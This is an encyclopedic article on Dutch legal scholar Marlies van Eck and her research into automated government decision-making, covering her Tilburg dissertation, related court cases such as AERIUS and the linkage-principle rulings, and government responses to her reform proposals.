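# Marlies van Eck: Dutch legal scholar of automated government decision-making

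## Early career in the Dutch tax and benefits administration

Marlies van Eck is a Dutch lawyer who worked in the tax and benefits administration. She studies how government computers make legally binding decisions about citizens, and what citizens can do when those decisions are wrong. Her Tilburg dissertation, *Geautomatiseerde ketenbesluiten & rechtsbescherming* (2018), found that neither citizens nor courts could check these decisions, and that errors spread from one agency to the next.

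Automated decision-making affects almost every household in the Netherlands, where computers work out who owes tax, who receives benefits and how much. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2018), the lower house of parliament, questioned the government about Van Eck's dissertation, and the childcare benefits scandal later drew national attention to the legal protection of benefit claimants. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry report on that period, *Blind voor mens en recht*, concluded that the branches of the state had failed for years to provide this protection.

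### Administrative decisions and how citizens contest them

Article 1:3 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act (Awb) defines an administrative decision (*besluit*) as a written ruling by a public authority that has legal effect under public law. A letter granting housing benefit to a particular tenant is an administrative decision, as is a tax assessment, but a leaflet explaining housing benefit is not. The classification matters because a citizen who receives an administrative decision can challenge it, first with the authority and then in court.

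The definition covers rulings by machine as well as by hand. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), an article in a Dutch law journal, applies it to decisions that come about without direct human involvement and lists the agencies that make them:

- The Tax Administration (Belastingdienst) imposes tax assessments. For many years it also housed the Benefits Office (Toeslagen), which pays income-dependent benefits towards rent, health insurance, childcare and the cost of raising children.
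- The Employee Insurance Agency (UWV) pays unemployment benefit.
- The Social Insurance Bank (SVB) pays child benefit.
- The Education Executive Agency (DUO) handles student finance.

Traffic fines based on number-plate recognition also belong on the list. These agencies depend on one another. Van Eck (2018) points out in *Computerbesluiten bij de overheid; recht en rekenen* that automatic collection of tax and contributions makes automatic payment of benefits possible. The work suits a computer well because it is repetitive and about money. A computer treats like cases alike, unaffected by mood, and officials gain time for the difficult files.

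A citizen who disagrees with a decision first lodges an objection (*bezwaar*) with the authority that made it, which must then reconsider. The citizen can then appeal to the district court, and after that to a higher court. For disputes with the Benefits Office, the highest court is the Council of State, and one of its judgments (Raad van State, 2013) shows how long this process can take. In July 2010 the Benefits Office refused a family the child-related budget (*kindgebonden budget*), an income-dependent supplement to child benefit. It rejected the family's objection in May 2011. In January 2012 the district court in Arnhem annulled the decision on the objection because the Office should have given the family a hearing, but it left the decision's legal effects in place, so the family still got no money. The Council of State upheld that outcome in March 2013, more than two and a half years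 after the refusal.

Appeals over child benefit go through the Central Appeals Tribunal and then to the Supreme Court, separately from the same family's dispute with the Benefits Office over a closely related payment for the same children. The family relied on a July 2011 ruling by the tribunal, which it said was based on its own circumstances and had found a breach of human rights. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in November 2012, while the dispute with the Benefits Office was still going on.

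### Legal training and government posts

Van Eck signed the 2018 article as *mr.dr.* *Mr.* is the title of a Dutch law graduate, and *dr.* refers to the doctorate she received at Tilburg University on 9 February 2018. Her law school and graduation year are not established. Neither Leiden University's short staff profile, *Marlies van Eck*, nor Radboud University's *Dr B.M.A. van Eck (Marlies)* gives them or the dates of her years in government.

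Van Eck certainly held two posts in the administration. In a footnote to the 2018 article, she says she was involved, as an official at the Benefits Office, in a case that the Council of State decided on 13 February 2013. She therefore worked there around the time of the litigation, though not necessarily for long before or after. The other post was in the office of the Tax Administration's chief information officer, which oversees its information systems. According to Leiden University, she worked there during her doctoral research, so before February 2018. It is unclear when she moved between the two posts, what rank she held or whether she had worked elsewhere first.

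Her part in the court case is equally unclear. "Involved" could mean anything from drafting the defence to advising on it.

### The 2013 case

The footnote identifies the ruling by its publication number, ECLI:NL:RVS:2013:BZ1256. The March judgment cites a ruling of the same date, 13 February 2013, in case 201202839/1/A2. The court, agency and treaty articles also match, so this is very probably van Eck's case, but the court heard seven such cases together in December 2012 and the footnote could refer to another of them. The March judgment restates the reasoning of the February ruling at length.

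The dispute was about the linkage principle (*koppelingsbeginsel*), which ties public benefits to a person's right of residence. Parliament introduced it in a 1998 act. According to the migration-law scholar Paul Minderhoud in *Scheurtjes in de Koppelingswet*, the government wanted to prevent benefits from helping people without lawful residence to stay, and to keep people still waiting for a permit from acquiring an appearance of legality that would make them hard to deport.

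The principle affects the child-related budget through child benefit. The Child Benefit Act excludes foreign nationals who lack certain kinds of residence right, so the SVB refuses them child benefit. Under the act on the child-related budget, only parents who qualify for child benefit can get the budget, and the Benefits Office told the court that it follows the SVB's judgment on this. The Benefits Office therefore refuses the budget as well, without making its own assessment of the family.

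The families argued that this breached Articles 8 and 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect family life and forbid discrimination. Much depended on how strict the test should be. A distinction based on nationality alone needs "very weighty reasons". The Council of State, following the Supreme Court, held that the Child Benefit Act also distinguishes by residence status, for which "sufficient reasons" are enough, and it found that the aims of the linkage principle met this test. It refused to make a general exception for families who had lived in the country for years with the authorities' knowledge, reasoning that the parents must have known their stay was uncertain.

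The court accepted that the rule might not apply to an individual in "very special circumstances", because Article 94 of the Dutch constitution sets aside a statutory rule where applying it would conflict with a binding treaty provision. If someone made a reasoned appeal to such circumstances, the Benefits Office had to examine it independently and could not simply point to the SVB, because the budget depends on income and losing both payments hits a family harder than losing one.

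In practice the exception was very narrow. The family in the March judgment described years of fear of having to return to Syria, and children born in the Netherlands who had grown up not knowing whether they could stay. The court did not consider these circumstances very special. It also rejected the claim that the budget kept the children above subsistence level, because the budget was not meant to guarantee a minimum income.

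The first success came in October 2014, in a case about a related rule under which a Dutch citizen or lawful resident loses these benefits when a partner has no lawful residence. According to Minderhoud's *Het doorgeslagen koppelingsbeginsel* (2022), a Chinese woman with a Dutch husband lost her residence permit for study when pregnancy and an aggressive cancer forced her to stop studying. Her husband's benefits ended when their daughter was two months old. State Secretary Eric Wiebes, answering the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kuiken en Groot* (2015), confirmed that the Benefits Office had won every earlier case of this kind. He said the ruling did not change policy or practice because it depended on the facts of one case.

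By January 2022 Minderhoud still counted only that one success under the partner rule, and thought the Council of State far too strict. International bodies were divided. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the Dutch approach in the case of a seriously ill mother who lost housing benefit because the son who cared for her had no lawful residence. The same year, the UN Human Rights Committee, whose views are authoritative but not binding, found a violation where the Netherlands had refused the child-related budget to a stateless mother. It also criticised the lack of clear criteria for exceptions. That criticism seems hard to answer, because claimants who have to prove "very special circumstances" need some idea of what those are, and one successful case in so many years gives them very little.

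The form of the rule in the March judgment connects it to van Eck's later subject, automated decision-making. The judgment does not mention computers, and a clerk applying the rule by hand would have reached the same result. But the Benefits Office needs only one fact to apply it, whether the SVB pays child benefit, and the SVB already has that on file, so the rule is about as easy to automate as a legal rule can be. The facts that might justify an exception, such as a diagnosis or a child's dependence on one parent, are not in any benefits database, so someone has to raise them and an official has to read them.

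Van Eck's more everyday example is the rule that two adults count as partners for benefits if they are registered at the same address and have a formal partnership or a child together. The legislature had a decent reason for this rule, because finding out who really lives as a couple would take too long. But the law still treats a separated couple as partners if the one who left has not yet found a permanent home or never told the municipality. Going to court often achieves little, because the judge has to follow the statute too. The remaining option is treaty law, and here van Eck cites the 2013 ruling.

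### Earlier scholarship on decision programs

The academic debate that van Eck joined was already more than thirty years old. In the Netherlands it began with *Trias Automatica*, a 1985 volume on automation in legislation, administration and the courts. One of its editors, Ernst Hirsch Ballin, described legal reasoning as hermeneutic, meaning that a lawyer goes back and forth between the text and its interpretation, using each to correct the other. A decision program cannot work that way. It contains statutes and policy rules translated into a form that lawyers do not normally read, and Hirsch Ballin feared that nobody would be able to understand or check it.

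In the same volume, J.H. van Kreveld argued that citizens, judges and the elected body that supervises an agency should all be able to check how it reached a decision. For that they need to know which facts the agency used, how it assessed and weighed them, and by what criteria. In 1993 Hans Franken made transparency one of the principles of proper government use of IT, deriving it from both democracy and the rule of law. That same year, Ig Snellen concluded from empirical research that decision systems threatened the transparency of regulation and administration.

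Van Eck reads these scholars as unanimous that government must be open about how it turns law into code. They agree on that but differ more on who should check it. Marga Groothuis looked to the courts. Data protection law already gave people a right to insight into the logic behind an automated decision, and Groothuis proposed writing that right into the Awb and giving litigants access to the programs. In a 2000 dissertation, Stavros Zouridis doubted that the courts were enough and suggested that an independent supervisor examine how the systems relate to the statutes. The difference matters in practice because a court examines a program only when somebody brings a case, and people who cannot tell that the program is wrong have little reason to bring one.

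The Norwegian scholars Jon Bing and Dag Wiese Schartum argued that programming a law always involves legal decisions, which makes this a legal problem as well as a technical one. Schartum observed that people who draft statutes do not answer every question; they rely on context and on the officials who will apply the text. A computer needs every step specified in advance. If a statute refers to where someone actually lives and the program looks up the registered address, the program's designer has settled a question of interpretation for every future case. Agencies also fill gaps in statutes with policy rules, but lawyers can read those rules and challenge them.

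"Always" may be a little strong. Some statutes already read like code, as van Eck acknowledges. The Housing Benefit Act restricts the benefit to adult tenants, which is a yes-or-no test. For incomes above a set minimum, it calculates the standard rent, one of the figures behind the benefit, with a formula:

standard rent = (a × Y²) + (b × Y)

Here Y is the income that counts for the benefit, and a ministerial regulation sets a and b for each type of household. Entering this formula correctly leaves a programmer almost no choices. The choices concern its inputs, such as who belongs to the household and which record of their income the program uses. Bing and Schartum's point applies best to these inputs and to open terms generally.

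In 2002, Mark Bovens and Zouridis published an article on how the civil service changes when programs take over its work, moving from street-level to system-level bureaucracy. The first term comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy because they have discretion to decide how a general rule applies to the person in front of them. Bovens and Zouridis described how large Dutch agencies had moved away from this in two steps. In the first, the screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handled individual files, but a computer program led them through the questions and limited the answers. In the second, the system-level bureaucracy, the program decides ordinary cases from start to finish. The remaining staff build and maintain the system, answer the public's questions or deal with objections.

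In this account, discretion moves to the people who design the system. It also changes in kind, because a designer's judgment affects everyone in the same category, while a welfare worker's affects one client. An official's prejudice or mood no longer influences the result, but people whose situation the designers did not foresee are worse off. It also becomes harder to say who is responsible, because the rules on administrative decisions are based on an authority looking at a case, which designers never do.

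Zouridis and B.W.N. de Waard later supervised van Eck's dissertation. In 2018, van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis returned to the 2002 argument in a joint article.

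## The Tilburg dissertation on automated chain decisions

In 1985, Hirsch Ballin feared that nobody would be able to check a decision program. Thirty years later, van Eck tried to check such programs at two government agencies. Van Eck defended the resulting dissertation in February 2018 and subtitled it a study of the practice of automated chain decisions about a financial interest.

Van Eck deliberately emphasized practice. She took from S.O. van Poelje, who wrote about administrative law in the 1970s, the idea that the law in force never quite matches the law as officials apply it. The gap is clearest in work-to-rule protests, when officials follow every rule to the letter and the agency comes to a halt.

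### The question and the definition

Van Eck (2019), in *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection*, an English summary of the dissertation, asks how automated chain decisions affect the legal protection of individual citizens. Dutch administrative lawyers had studied the decision itself closely, but they had often ignored how agencies arrive at it, and the law did not force them to examine this. In Germany, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion. A Dutch authority needs no such permission, because the way it carries out its tasks is treated as an internal matter, as van Eck explains in *No Taxation Without Automation* (2019). Employers, the UWV and the Tax Administration together make it possible to redistribute 156 billion euros, about 60% of the state budget, and they exchange some 20 billion pieces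 of data a year.

Van Eck had to write her own definition of an automated chain decision because Dutch law had none, and it still has none. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, found many definitions in policy documents but no statutory one. Van Eck's definition starts from the ordinary administrative decision of article 1:3 Awb and adds the conditions that a computer makes the decision without direct human involvement, that it relies on data processed by other organisations in a chain, and that the result affects a decision by another agency. This excludes programs that only suggest an outcome to an official and fully automatic decisions that no other agency uses.

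Van Eck defines a chain as a group of public authorities that automatically exchange data about citizens in order to make administrative decisions. They depend on one another for this but pursue different aims, and none has authority over the others.

The dissertation leaves out two related subjects. One is punitive fines, which computers also often impose without human involvement. The English summary gives no reason for leaving them out, but a plausible one is that fines involve the safeguards of criminal procedure, such as the presumption of innocence, and would have needed a separate legal framework.

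The other is data protection law, and van Eck does give a reason for leaving it out. A breach of data protection rules does not lead to the annulment of a decision in the way that an appeal to an administrative court can. This is a fair point about remedies, since someone who has wrongly lost a benefit mainly wants the refusal annulled. But the choice has a drawback, because Groothuis had found a right to insight into the logic of an automated decision in data protection law, and the lack of such insight became one of the dissertation's main findings. Van Eck has not assumed that European law would fill this gap, writing in 2019 that article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts purely automated decisions, was not the final answer to automated decision-making by government.

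### Five elements and four principles

Legal protection, in the dissertation, covers more than the right to go to court. It includes the norms that apply while an agency is still making its decision, since a well-made decision may leave nothing to dispute. To apply those norms, van Eck divides the process into five elements:

1. Collecting information: the data that the agency uses and where they come from.
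2. Decision rules: the instructions into which programmers have translated the statute.
3. The decision: the application of those instructions to one person.
4. Feedback: the citizen's complaint, objection or appeal.
5. Propagation: the use of the decision by other agencies in the chain for decisions of their own.

Lawyers would recognise most of this sequence, which parallels the stages in Dutch textbooks from preparation to final legal effect. But van Eck treats the process as information handling as well as law, so she follows the decision after it has left the agency.

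She then tests the elements against four principles of good administration. Under *fair play*, an authority should be open and give the citizen a fair chance. *Carefulness*, a Dutch principle, requires it to establish the relevant facts properly and, in van Eck's reading, to avoid disproportionate results. The *right of defence*, which article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes in the right to good administration, allows people to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them. *Equality and non-discrimination* require it to treat like cases alike and, just as important here, unlike cases differently. Van Eck drew the content of these principles from Dutch textbooks, a 1984 report by the Dutch society for administrative law, the Awb and its parliamentary history, Council of Europe documents, and case law.

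A researcher can combine elements with principles to form questions for an agency. For example, applying equality to the decision rules means asking how the program determines which cases are alike, which categories of applicants it distinguishes, and why.

The fieldwork, done in 2015 and 2016, consisted of two case studies, one of child benefit at the SVB and one of income tax at the Tax Administration. The two look much the same as information systems but are close to opposites legally, since the SVB pays out benefits and the Tax Administration collects taxes. A problem found in both would therefore be hard to attribute to the peculiarities of either body of law.

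### Child benefit at the SVB

When parents register a birth, the municipality enters the child in the national population register and the SVB automatically receives the data. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018), in *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat*, describe how the computer then prepares the child benefit application, which in a standard case the parents only have to confirm. Parents who think the data are wrong can change them or explain the problem on the form, and an official then looks into it.

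In 2014 the computer decided 77% of applications without human involvement. The agency distinguishes "easy" cases, which the program can handle, from "hard" ones, which it cannot or should not. A case may be hard because the databases lack some of the facts, as often happens when a family has ties to another country. It may also be too uncommon to justify building software for it, or it may match a profile that suggests fraud. A hard case may therefore be legally straightforward, while a complicated one may be classed as easy because no database records what makes the family unusual.

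The 77% figure also understates the degree of automation because it covers only the initial application. After an award, nearly everything runs automatically until the child turns 18. The program changes the amount when the child turns six and twelve, and raises the payment when a sibling is born. According to van Eck and colleagues, parents receive a formal decision about the changes at six and twelve only if they ask for one. Just under two million people were entitled to child benefit in 2014.

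### Income tax at the Tax Administration

In the tax case, employers withhold tax and contributions from wages and send in the money and the data. They use payroll software, so the private companies that build it also help carry out tax law. Each year these companies receive specifications for making their programs comply. The UWV passes on each employee's data to the Tax Administration, which uses them to fill in the annual return and calculate the tax in advance. The taxpayer checks the figures, corrects them where necessary and signs the return.

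A computer then decides 90% of the roughly 11 million returns. As at the SVB, the program separates easy from hard cases, but van Eck found that officials at the Tax Administration see only some of the hard ones, selected mostly by risk of fraud. At most one return in ten, or about 1.1 million a year, therefore gets human attention, and a complicated but honest return is less likely to get it than one that looks suspicious. This somewhat weakens the argument that automation frees officials to work on difficult cases.

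As well as determining the tax bill, the assessment sets the citizen's official income (*authentiek inkomensgegeven*), which goes into a national register. Other agencies must use that figure wherever the law prescribes it, for instance to calculate an income-dependent benefit.

An estimated 3.5 million people pay tax on their wages but do not have to file a return. Their official income goes straight into the register, and they receive no decision about it that they could contest. They can contest the figure only when another agency uses it in a decision. Van Eck is not very worried about this arrangement, because legal protection then extends to the figure itself. But people may first learn of a mistake in their registered income when they lose a benefit because of it.

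### What the case studies found

In collecting information, both agencies did well on fair play and carefulness but did not meet the standard of equality. Van Eck calls it unlawful that they relied on what the databases contained and took no account of relevant circumstances missing from them, even where those circumstances might have had legal consequences.

The decision rules were the biggest disappointment. The SVB did not provide its rules. The Tax Administration let van Eck study part of the rules in its assessment system, but they were unsuitable for her research. Van Eck later explained that some instructions had been unavailable because nobody had recorded them. The recorded ones were long series of mathematical equations that work well for a computer but are hard for a lawyer, citizen or judge to follow. She could not establish whether the instructions complied with the law, let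 alone answer her more detailed questions about equal treatment.

This is the first of two "weak links" that van Eck identifies in legal protection. Without knowing how the program reached its result, a citizen cannot fully contest it and a judge cannot fully determine whether it is lawful. Van Eck expects that agencies faced with questions will in practice reconstruct the individual decision. That may satisfy the person who asked, but a reconstruction is written afterwards and may not match the instructions the computer followed, which also apply to everyone else in the same position.

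Automated decisions can also lag behind changes in the law. An official can apply a new court ruling the next morning, but a program keeps applying the old interpretation until somebody changes the code. As van Eck roughly puts it, the application of the law solidifies once it is in code. Outsiders who cannot read the rules cannot tell whether the agency has updated them.

In May 2017 the Council of State ruled on AERIUS, a program that authorities use in deciding on permits for activities that increase nitrogen, such as keeping more livestock. It held that a program behind a decision must not be a black box, and that the authority must disclose the choices, data and assumptions in it fully and in good time. The Supreme Court confirmed this standard in August 2018, as van Eck and colleagues report. The government pointed out in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2018) that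 people could in principle request computer instructions under the freedom of information act. Both routes help only if the authority has something readable to hand over. If nobody has written the rules down, a court can rule against the authority but still cannot see how the program works.

The third element, the decision itself, came out better. Both agencies met the standard of fair play, and the SVB's decisions were proportionate, but van Eck found a gap between norm and practice at the Tax Administration. Tax law sometimes treats the situation on one reference date as decisive, even if it does not match the facts for the rest of the year. That may be a sensible simplification for calculating tax, but it becomes a problem when another agency bases a decision on the result. The legislature chose the simplification for a different purpose, and the consequences may be disproportionate.

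Officials became involved again at the feedback stage. In almost every situation where a citizen complained, objected or called, an official looked at the case, which van Eck judged to be in line with carefulness and the right of defence. At the SVB, staff who answered the phone had the authority and software to solve many problems immediately, which kept them from growing into formal disputes. The Tax Administration offered no such immediate personal help, but tax law gives people more ways to get an assessment changed after the six-week objection period, if they can understand the rules.

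Even so, feedback did not adequately protect equal treatment. Someone who wants to argue that the agency treated a similar person better needs to know how the program defines "similar", but the decision rules were not accessible. National statutes also did not always let officials consider personal circumstances, even where ignoring them might be discrimination under international law. The families who went to the Council of State over the child-related budget in 2013 had faced the same obstacle.

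### How a refusal spreads

The second weak point is propagation. Van Eck illustrates it with the link between child benefit and the child-related budget, which was also at issue in the 2013 case.

Normally the connection helps parents. The government explained to the Tweede Kamer (2021) that parents who receive child benefit and already get another income-dependent benefit, often the one for health insurance, count by law as having applied for the child-related budget. The Benefits Office can then use the data it has to award the budget without a separate form.

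Suppose that the SVB wrongly refuses child benefit in March. It passes this result to the Benefits Office as data, so the parent does not get the child-related budget either. The parent objects to the SVB's refusal and wins in November. The refusal is then legally void from the start, and the SVB can pay the arrears fairly easily.

The Benefits Office's refusal is a separate decision, which the SVB has no power to withdraw, so somebody has to get the Benefits Office to reconsider the months since March. The office's computers may not be able to process a retroactive change. Van Eck found that many systems have no instruction for treating something as though it had never happened, which lawyers do all the time. Where a system does have one, agencies may hesitate to use it because they fear how the correction will affect computers further along the chain. The parent can therefore win the case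 against the SVB and still miss several months of the child-related budget.

The dissertation finds a breach of the right of defence, even though objections work reasonably well, because the decision has already entered the chain by the time the citizen can respond to it. A successful objection does not necessarily reverse everything that followed.

The other objection to propagation concerns equality, and it applies even when each decision is correct. A database entry is a simplification of someone's life, and the legal category built on it simplifies further. Each time another agency reuses the result, the difference from reality can grow. A reference date that does little harm in one scheme may cause a person to lose several benefits at once, but no agency systematically looks at the total effect. Van Eck found that even when the consequences became visible, the agency that had made the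 original decision did not consider them its responsibility. Nobody is in charge of a chain, so the citizen has to work out which agency can solve the problem. Sometimes the agencies do not know either, and in van Eck's description they "ping pong" the taxpayer between them.

Van Eck retells a newspaper story from June 2018 that shows how long this can last. Thieves stole a woman's car, but the vehicle registration authority kept it in her name for about twenty years. Her debts mounted as the Tax Administration's computers sent her demands for road tax and the registration authority's computers fined her for missing the car's periodic inspections. The authority eventually took the car off her name but refused to do so retroactively, citing the purity of the system. The case was not part of the fieldwork, and one newspaper story cannot show how common such problems are, but it involves the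 same mechanism that the dissertation describes. In advice to the government that the Tweede Kamer (2018) received, the Council of State similarly warned that once a decision combines data from several agencies, nobody can trace whether those data are correct, while the citizen still has to prove the error.

### How far the findings reach

The case studies do not show how often the computers were wrong. Van Eck did not recalculate a sample of decisions, and without usable decision rules she could not have tested the programs as a whole. Her finding about those rules is compatible both with the SVB having decided every child benefit application correctly and with a systematic error that affected thousands of families. Nobody outside the agencies could tell which. That is a problem for legal protection even if every decision was correct, because an appeal is meant to let someone other than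 the agency check.

In some of her other conclusions, van Eck goes further and argues that the process itself breaks legal norms. She writes that agencies unlawfully ignored circumstances missing from their databases, and that propagation violates the right of defence. These conclusions depend on how she reads four rather open principles, and another lawyer could apply a less demanding standard, particularly for equality, where the agencies fell short at most stages.

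Van Eck studied only two cases in a country with, in her words, countless chains. But the two agencies worked under quite different bodies of law and had the same trouble with their decision rules, so other large agencies that calculate payments from shared data probably had it too. The findings apply less to permits and other decisions that require more judgment, and little to self-learning systems, since both agencies used programs that apply rules written by people.

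Van Eck worked for the Tax Administration's chief information officer at the time, so she was also studying her own employer. She still found that it did worse than the SVB on proportionality. Her position probably made the result on decision rules more convincing. She could not find out how the tax authority's information systems applied the law, even though she was a lawyer in the office that oversaw them and had better access than almost any taxpayer.

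## Proposals for reform and the first responses, 2018 to 2020

Van Eck left government service within months of receiving her doctorate, though the exact date is not established. Around the end of May 2018 she was still at the Ministry of Finance, which includes the Tax Administration. By November, according to the author's note in her article on computer decisions, she was an assistant professor at eLaw, Leiden University's institute for law and digital technology, and an independent adviser on artificial intelligence and law. The university lists her field there as digital government.

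While working for the ministry, van Eck wrote *Algorithms are a magic show* in a private capacity for the Rathenau Institute, which studies how technology affects society. The essay is undated, but its author's note mentions a talk in Utrecht on 25 May, very probably in 2018. The essay is about the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who between 1964 and 1966 wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what people typed or asking a follow-up question. Weizenbaum wanted to show that computers do not understand language, but many people concluded the opposite. Some psychiatrists thought the program could become an almost fully automated therapy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him program ELIZA, yet she wanted him out of the room while she used it. He concluded that people at every level of education exaggerate the powers of technology they do not understand.

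Van Eck thought the same was true of government algorithms, whose instructions she had been unable to follow in her own research. She advised people who believed in such systems to admit that they did not understand them either, and to look at them more critically.

The comparison is a little loose, because Weizenbaum fully understood ELIZA and could have explained it. Such an explanation was harder to get in the agencies van Eck studied. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) write in *Automated Discretion* that programmers had been adding to these old applications for years, and that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process.

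### Three remedies and a stolen car

Van Eck's November 2018 article in the law journal *Ars Aequi* opens with the case of the woman whose stolen car stayed registered in her name and ends with three proposals for restoring legal protection. The case is a good test of the proposals because its history is now known in detail. In *Towards Principles of Good Digital Administration*, Widlak, van Eck and Peeters call the woman Saskia and trace her troubles to a message the police sent the day after the theft.

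Saskia reported the car stolen on 30 April 1998. The police found it the next day and told the vehicle registration authority, but not Saskia, that the theft had ended. The authority made her the registered owner again. In August she received a reminder to have the car inspected, and soon afterwards the first demands for road tax. When she complained, the Tax Administration cited the vehicle register, and the registration authority insisted that the register was correct. She paid for years to avoid legal trouble, until she lost her job and the judicial collection agency pursued her for the debts.

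In 2011 Saskia finally got her name removed from the register, but not retroactively. The police message came to light after she wrote to the mayor of Rotterdam in March 2014. The police apologised that September, and the Tax Administration then agreed to cancel the outstanding tax, though it could not go back more than five years. The collection agency would not refund the fines she had paid because it had sent the money to The Hague years before.

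Van Eck's first proposal is a general hardship clause, or a principle of individual justice, for laws that computers apply. An authority or court could then depart from a rule if its consequences for someone in a special situation were disproportionate. This would have allowed the Tax Administration to waive Saskia's road tax while the car was still in her name. The clause suits her case because the register was accurate in a narrow sense, as the police had found the car and it was no longer stolen, yet it was absurd to tax her for a car she did not have. But an official would first have had to believe her, and for years nobody did. Waiving the tax would also have left the fines for missed inspections in place.

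The second proposal is that agencies publish their decision rules in a form that lay people can read, so that anyone can check how the programmer interpreted the law. This would probably have helped Saskia least. She could easily guess that registered owners pay road tax, but she needed to know a fact about her own file, that the police had reported the end of the theft. A published rule on how such reports affect the register might have prompted her to ask whether the police had made one, but that is a lot to expect of someone who thinks her car is still missing.

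The third proposal is a duty on agencies in a chain to solve problem cases together, by giving each other legal and administrative help. Van Eck also suggests amending the Awb to make them jointly responsible for a decision, so that a court could deal with several authorities in one case. This proposal fits Saskia's situation best, since each agency had been able to send her to another. Joint responsibility might not have covered the police, however, who made the original mistake but did not tax or fine her. A legal duty also cannot recover old payment data that an agency's computers can no longer retrieve. Van Eck therefore argues that the systems themselves must allow retroactive correction.

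In June 2018, two members of parliament for the Socialist Party asked the government about Saskia's case. By early September they had received only a notice that the answer would be late.

### The state secretary's answer

The government had by then responded to the dissertation. On 13 February 2018, four days after the defence, Middendorp and Koopmans, MPs for the liberal party VVD, submitted five questions about press coverage of the dissertation. State Secretary Knops of the Interior replied on 29 March, also on behalf of the Minister for Legal Protection. The exchange appears in *Vragen van de leden Middendorp en Koopmans (beiden VVD) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2018).

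Knops answered the first question by confirming that he knew of the coverage. The second question was about the dissertation's conclusion that citizens lacked sufficient legal protection. Knops agreed that automated chain decisions were complex and said that citizens should not suffer because the government chose to use computers. He also accepted that errors should be easier to correct than they were according to the dissertation, but he did not say whether he shared its conclusion. He thought existing law already required agencies to correct mistakes and give proper reasons, and that citizens would gain more from cooperative agencies than from new rules.

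Knops said van Eck agreed with him on that last point, which is odd because in the *Ars Aequi* article she proposed a general hardship clause, citing her dissertation, and a possible change to the Awb. He may have had a narrower passage in mind, but she was clearly less satisfied with the existing law than his answer suggests.

The third question was whether outsiders really had no access to the computer instructions. Knops pointed to the freedom of information act and promised a policy paper on open source software that would consider publishing source code more often. He had also commissioned a study of how government used algorithms, due in the second half of 2018.

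On the fourth question, whether an independent body should check the instructions, Knops saw no reason for one at that stage. He said people could challenge an automated decision in court like any other, and the state should ensure during the legislative process that instructions could be traced back to the law. This is the weakest part of his answer, because van Eck had found that courts could not check the instructions without usable decision rules. On the fifth question, whether the dissertation gave him reason to change the law, he referred to his earlier answers, which contained no plan to do so.

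### AERIUS and the duty to explain

Knops did not name the case law he relied on, but he spoke of an agency's "choices, data and assumptions", the language of the Council of State's AERIUS ruling of 17 May 2017. Van Eck had annotated that ruling for the journal *Computerrecht*.

The foundation Werkgroep Behoud de Peel had challenged the province of Noord-Brabant over nitrogen permits for farms. The law required the province to use the ministry's program, AERIUS, for these permits. The Council's advisory division later explained in Raad van State (2018) that the parties could not see how AERIUS reached its results and so could not check whether a project would damage protected nature areas. The court held that the responsible ministers had to disclose how the program worked on their own initiative and in a form accessible to outsiders. Because they had not done so, the permit lacked adequate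 reasons. In Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* (2020), the constitutional lawyer Jurgen Goossens called the case a red flag because the minister herself could not explain the system.

In July 2018 the court refined the duty in a case about the Blankenburg tunnel. It distinguished data that an authority enters for a particular project, such as traffic volumes and speed limits, from standard input such as maps and fixed calculation modules. The authority must provide the project data without being asked, but it has to provide standard input only if the other party says in good time which items it needs.

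Van Eck cites the 2017 ruling in support of publishing decision rules. It helps her case because an authority can no longer defend a decision by pointing to a program that nobody can examine. But the court required only enough openness for a party to dispute the result, not a full set of rules in plain language. The 2018 refinement also favours parties with expertise. An environmental group can hire someone who knows which calculation module to ask for, while a parent who has lost a benefit may not know that such modules exist.

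A parliamentary motion asked the government to work towards publishing the source code of algorithms that considerably affect citizens. According to van Eck and colleagues, the Minister for Legal Protection replied that publishing the decision rules would create extra work and add little to transparency.

The minister had a point about source code because few citizens can read it, and van Eck and colleagues agree that publishing it would not be enough. They propose instead that agencies actively explain their decision rules, their interpretation of the law, the facts they use and the point at which they treat something as a fact. This would create more work, but it answers the objection that nobody would benefit. Agencies would also need to keep old versions because, as Goossens points out, a court has to know which rule and which data applied when the computer made the decision.

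### The Council of State's advice

The Council of State's advisory division, which is separate from its judges, gave the government unsolicited advice on digitalisation on 31 August 2018. The advice cites van Eck's dissertation to show how data can change meaning between agencies. Parents must be residents of the Netherlands to receive child benefit, and for this purpose the law defines a home address differently from the population register. The SVB nevertheless takes most addresses from the register.

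This citation is good evidence that the Council used van Eck's research, but it does not show that she inspired its recommendations. The Council had also spoken to the Court of Audit, the National Ombudsman, the data protection authority and several ministries, and it drew on other cases. In one, somebody used a man's stolen driving licence to register 140 cars in his name. He faced 11,000 euros in fines, spent eighteen days in detention and lost his job. The registration authority took sixteen years to remove the cars from his name.

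The Council's proposal was close to van Eck's hardship clause. It wanted agencies to have enough discretion to depart from their decision rules and databases when following them would plainly wrong someone. It admitted that this could lead to arbitrary decisions, but suggested that a decision rule is only a translation of the law, so an agency with good reason to depart from the rule does not necessarily break the law. That argument works if the programmer has translated a statute too rigidly, but it helps less if the statute itself is rigid, as with the rule that treats some separated couples as benefit partners. Van Eck's clause would do more in such cases.

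The Raad van State was more cautious than van Eck about disclosing decision rules. It recommended that agencies explain in every decision, in accessible language, which automated rules they had applied and which data came from elsewhere. But it thought that publishing the complete rules would often be unworkable and of limited use to individuals. An explanation of their own decision is probably more useful to most people with a dispute, but it would not show a researcher or a journalist how the program treats everyone else, which is what van Eck had tried to find out.

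The two differed most over chains. The Council considered giving a supervisor powers over an entire chain, or giving the agency that makes the final decision powers over the others. It rejected both ideas because they would require a complicated redistribution of responsibilities without necessarily helping the person concerned. Van Eck's joint responsibility would not put one agency in command of another, so the Council did not reject her exact proposal, though its concern about complexity applies there too. In her *Ars Aequi* article, she argues that the present arrangement is unfair because agencies benefit from using each other's data while citizens bear the disadvantages.

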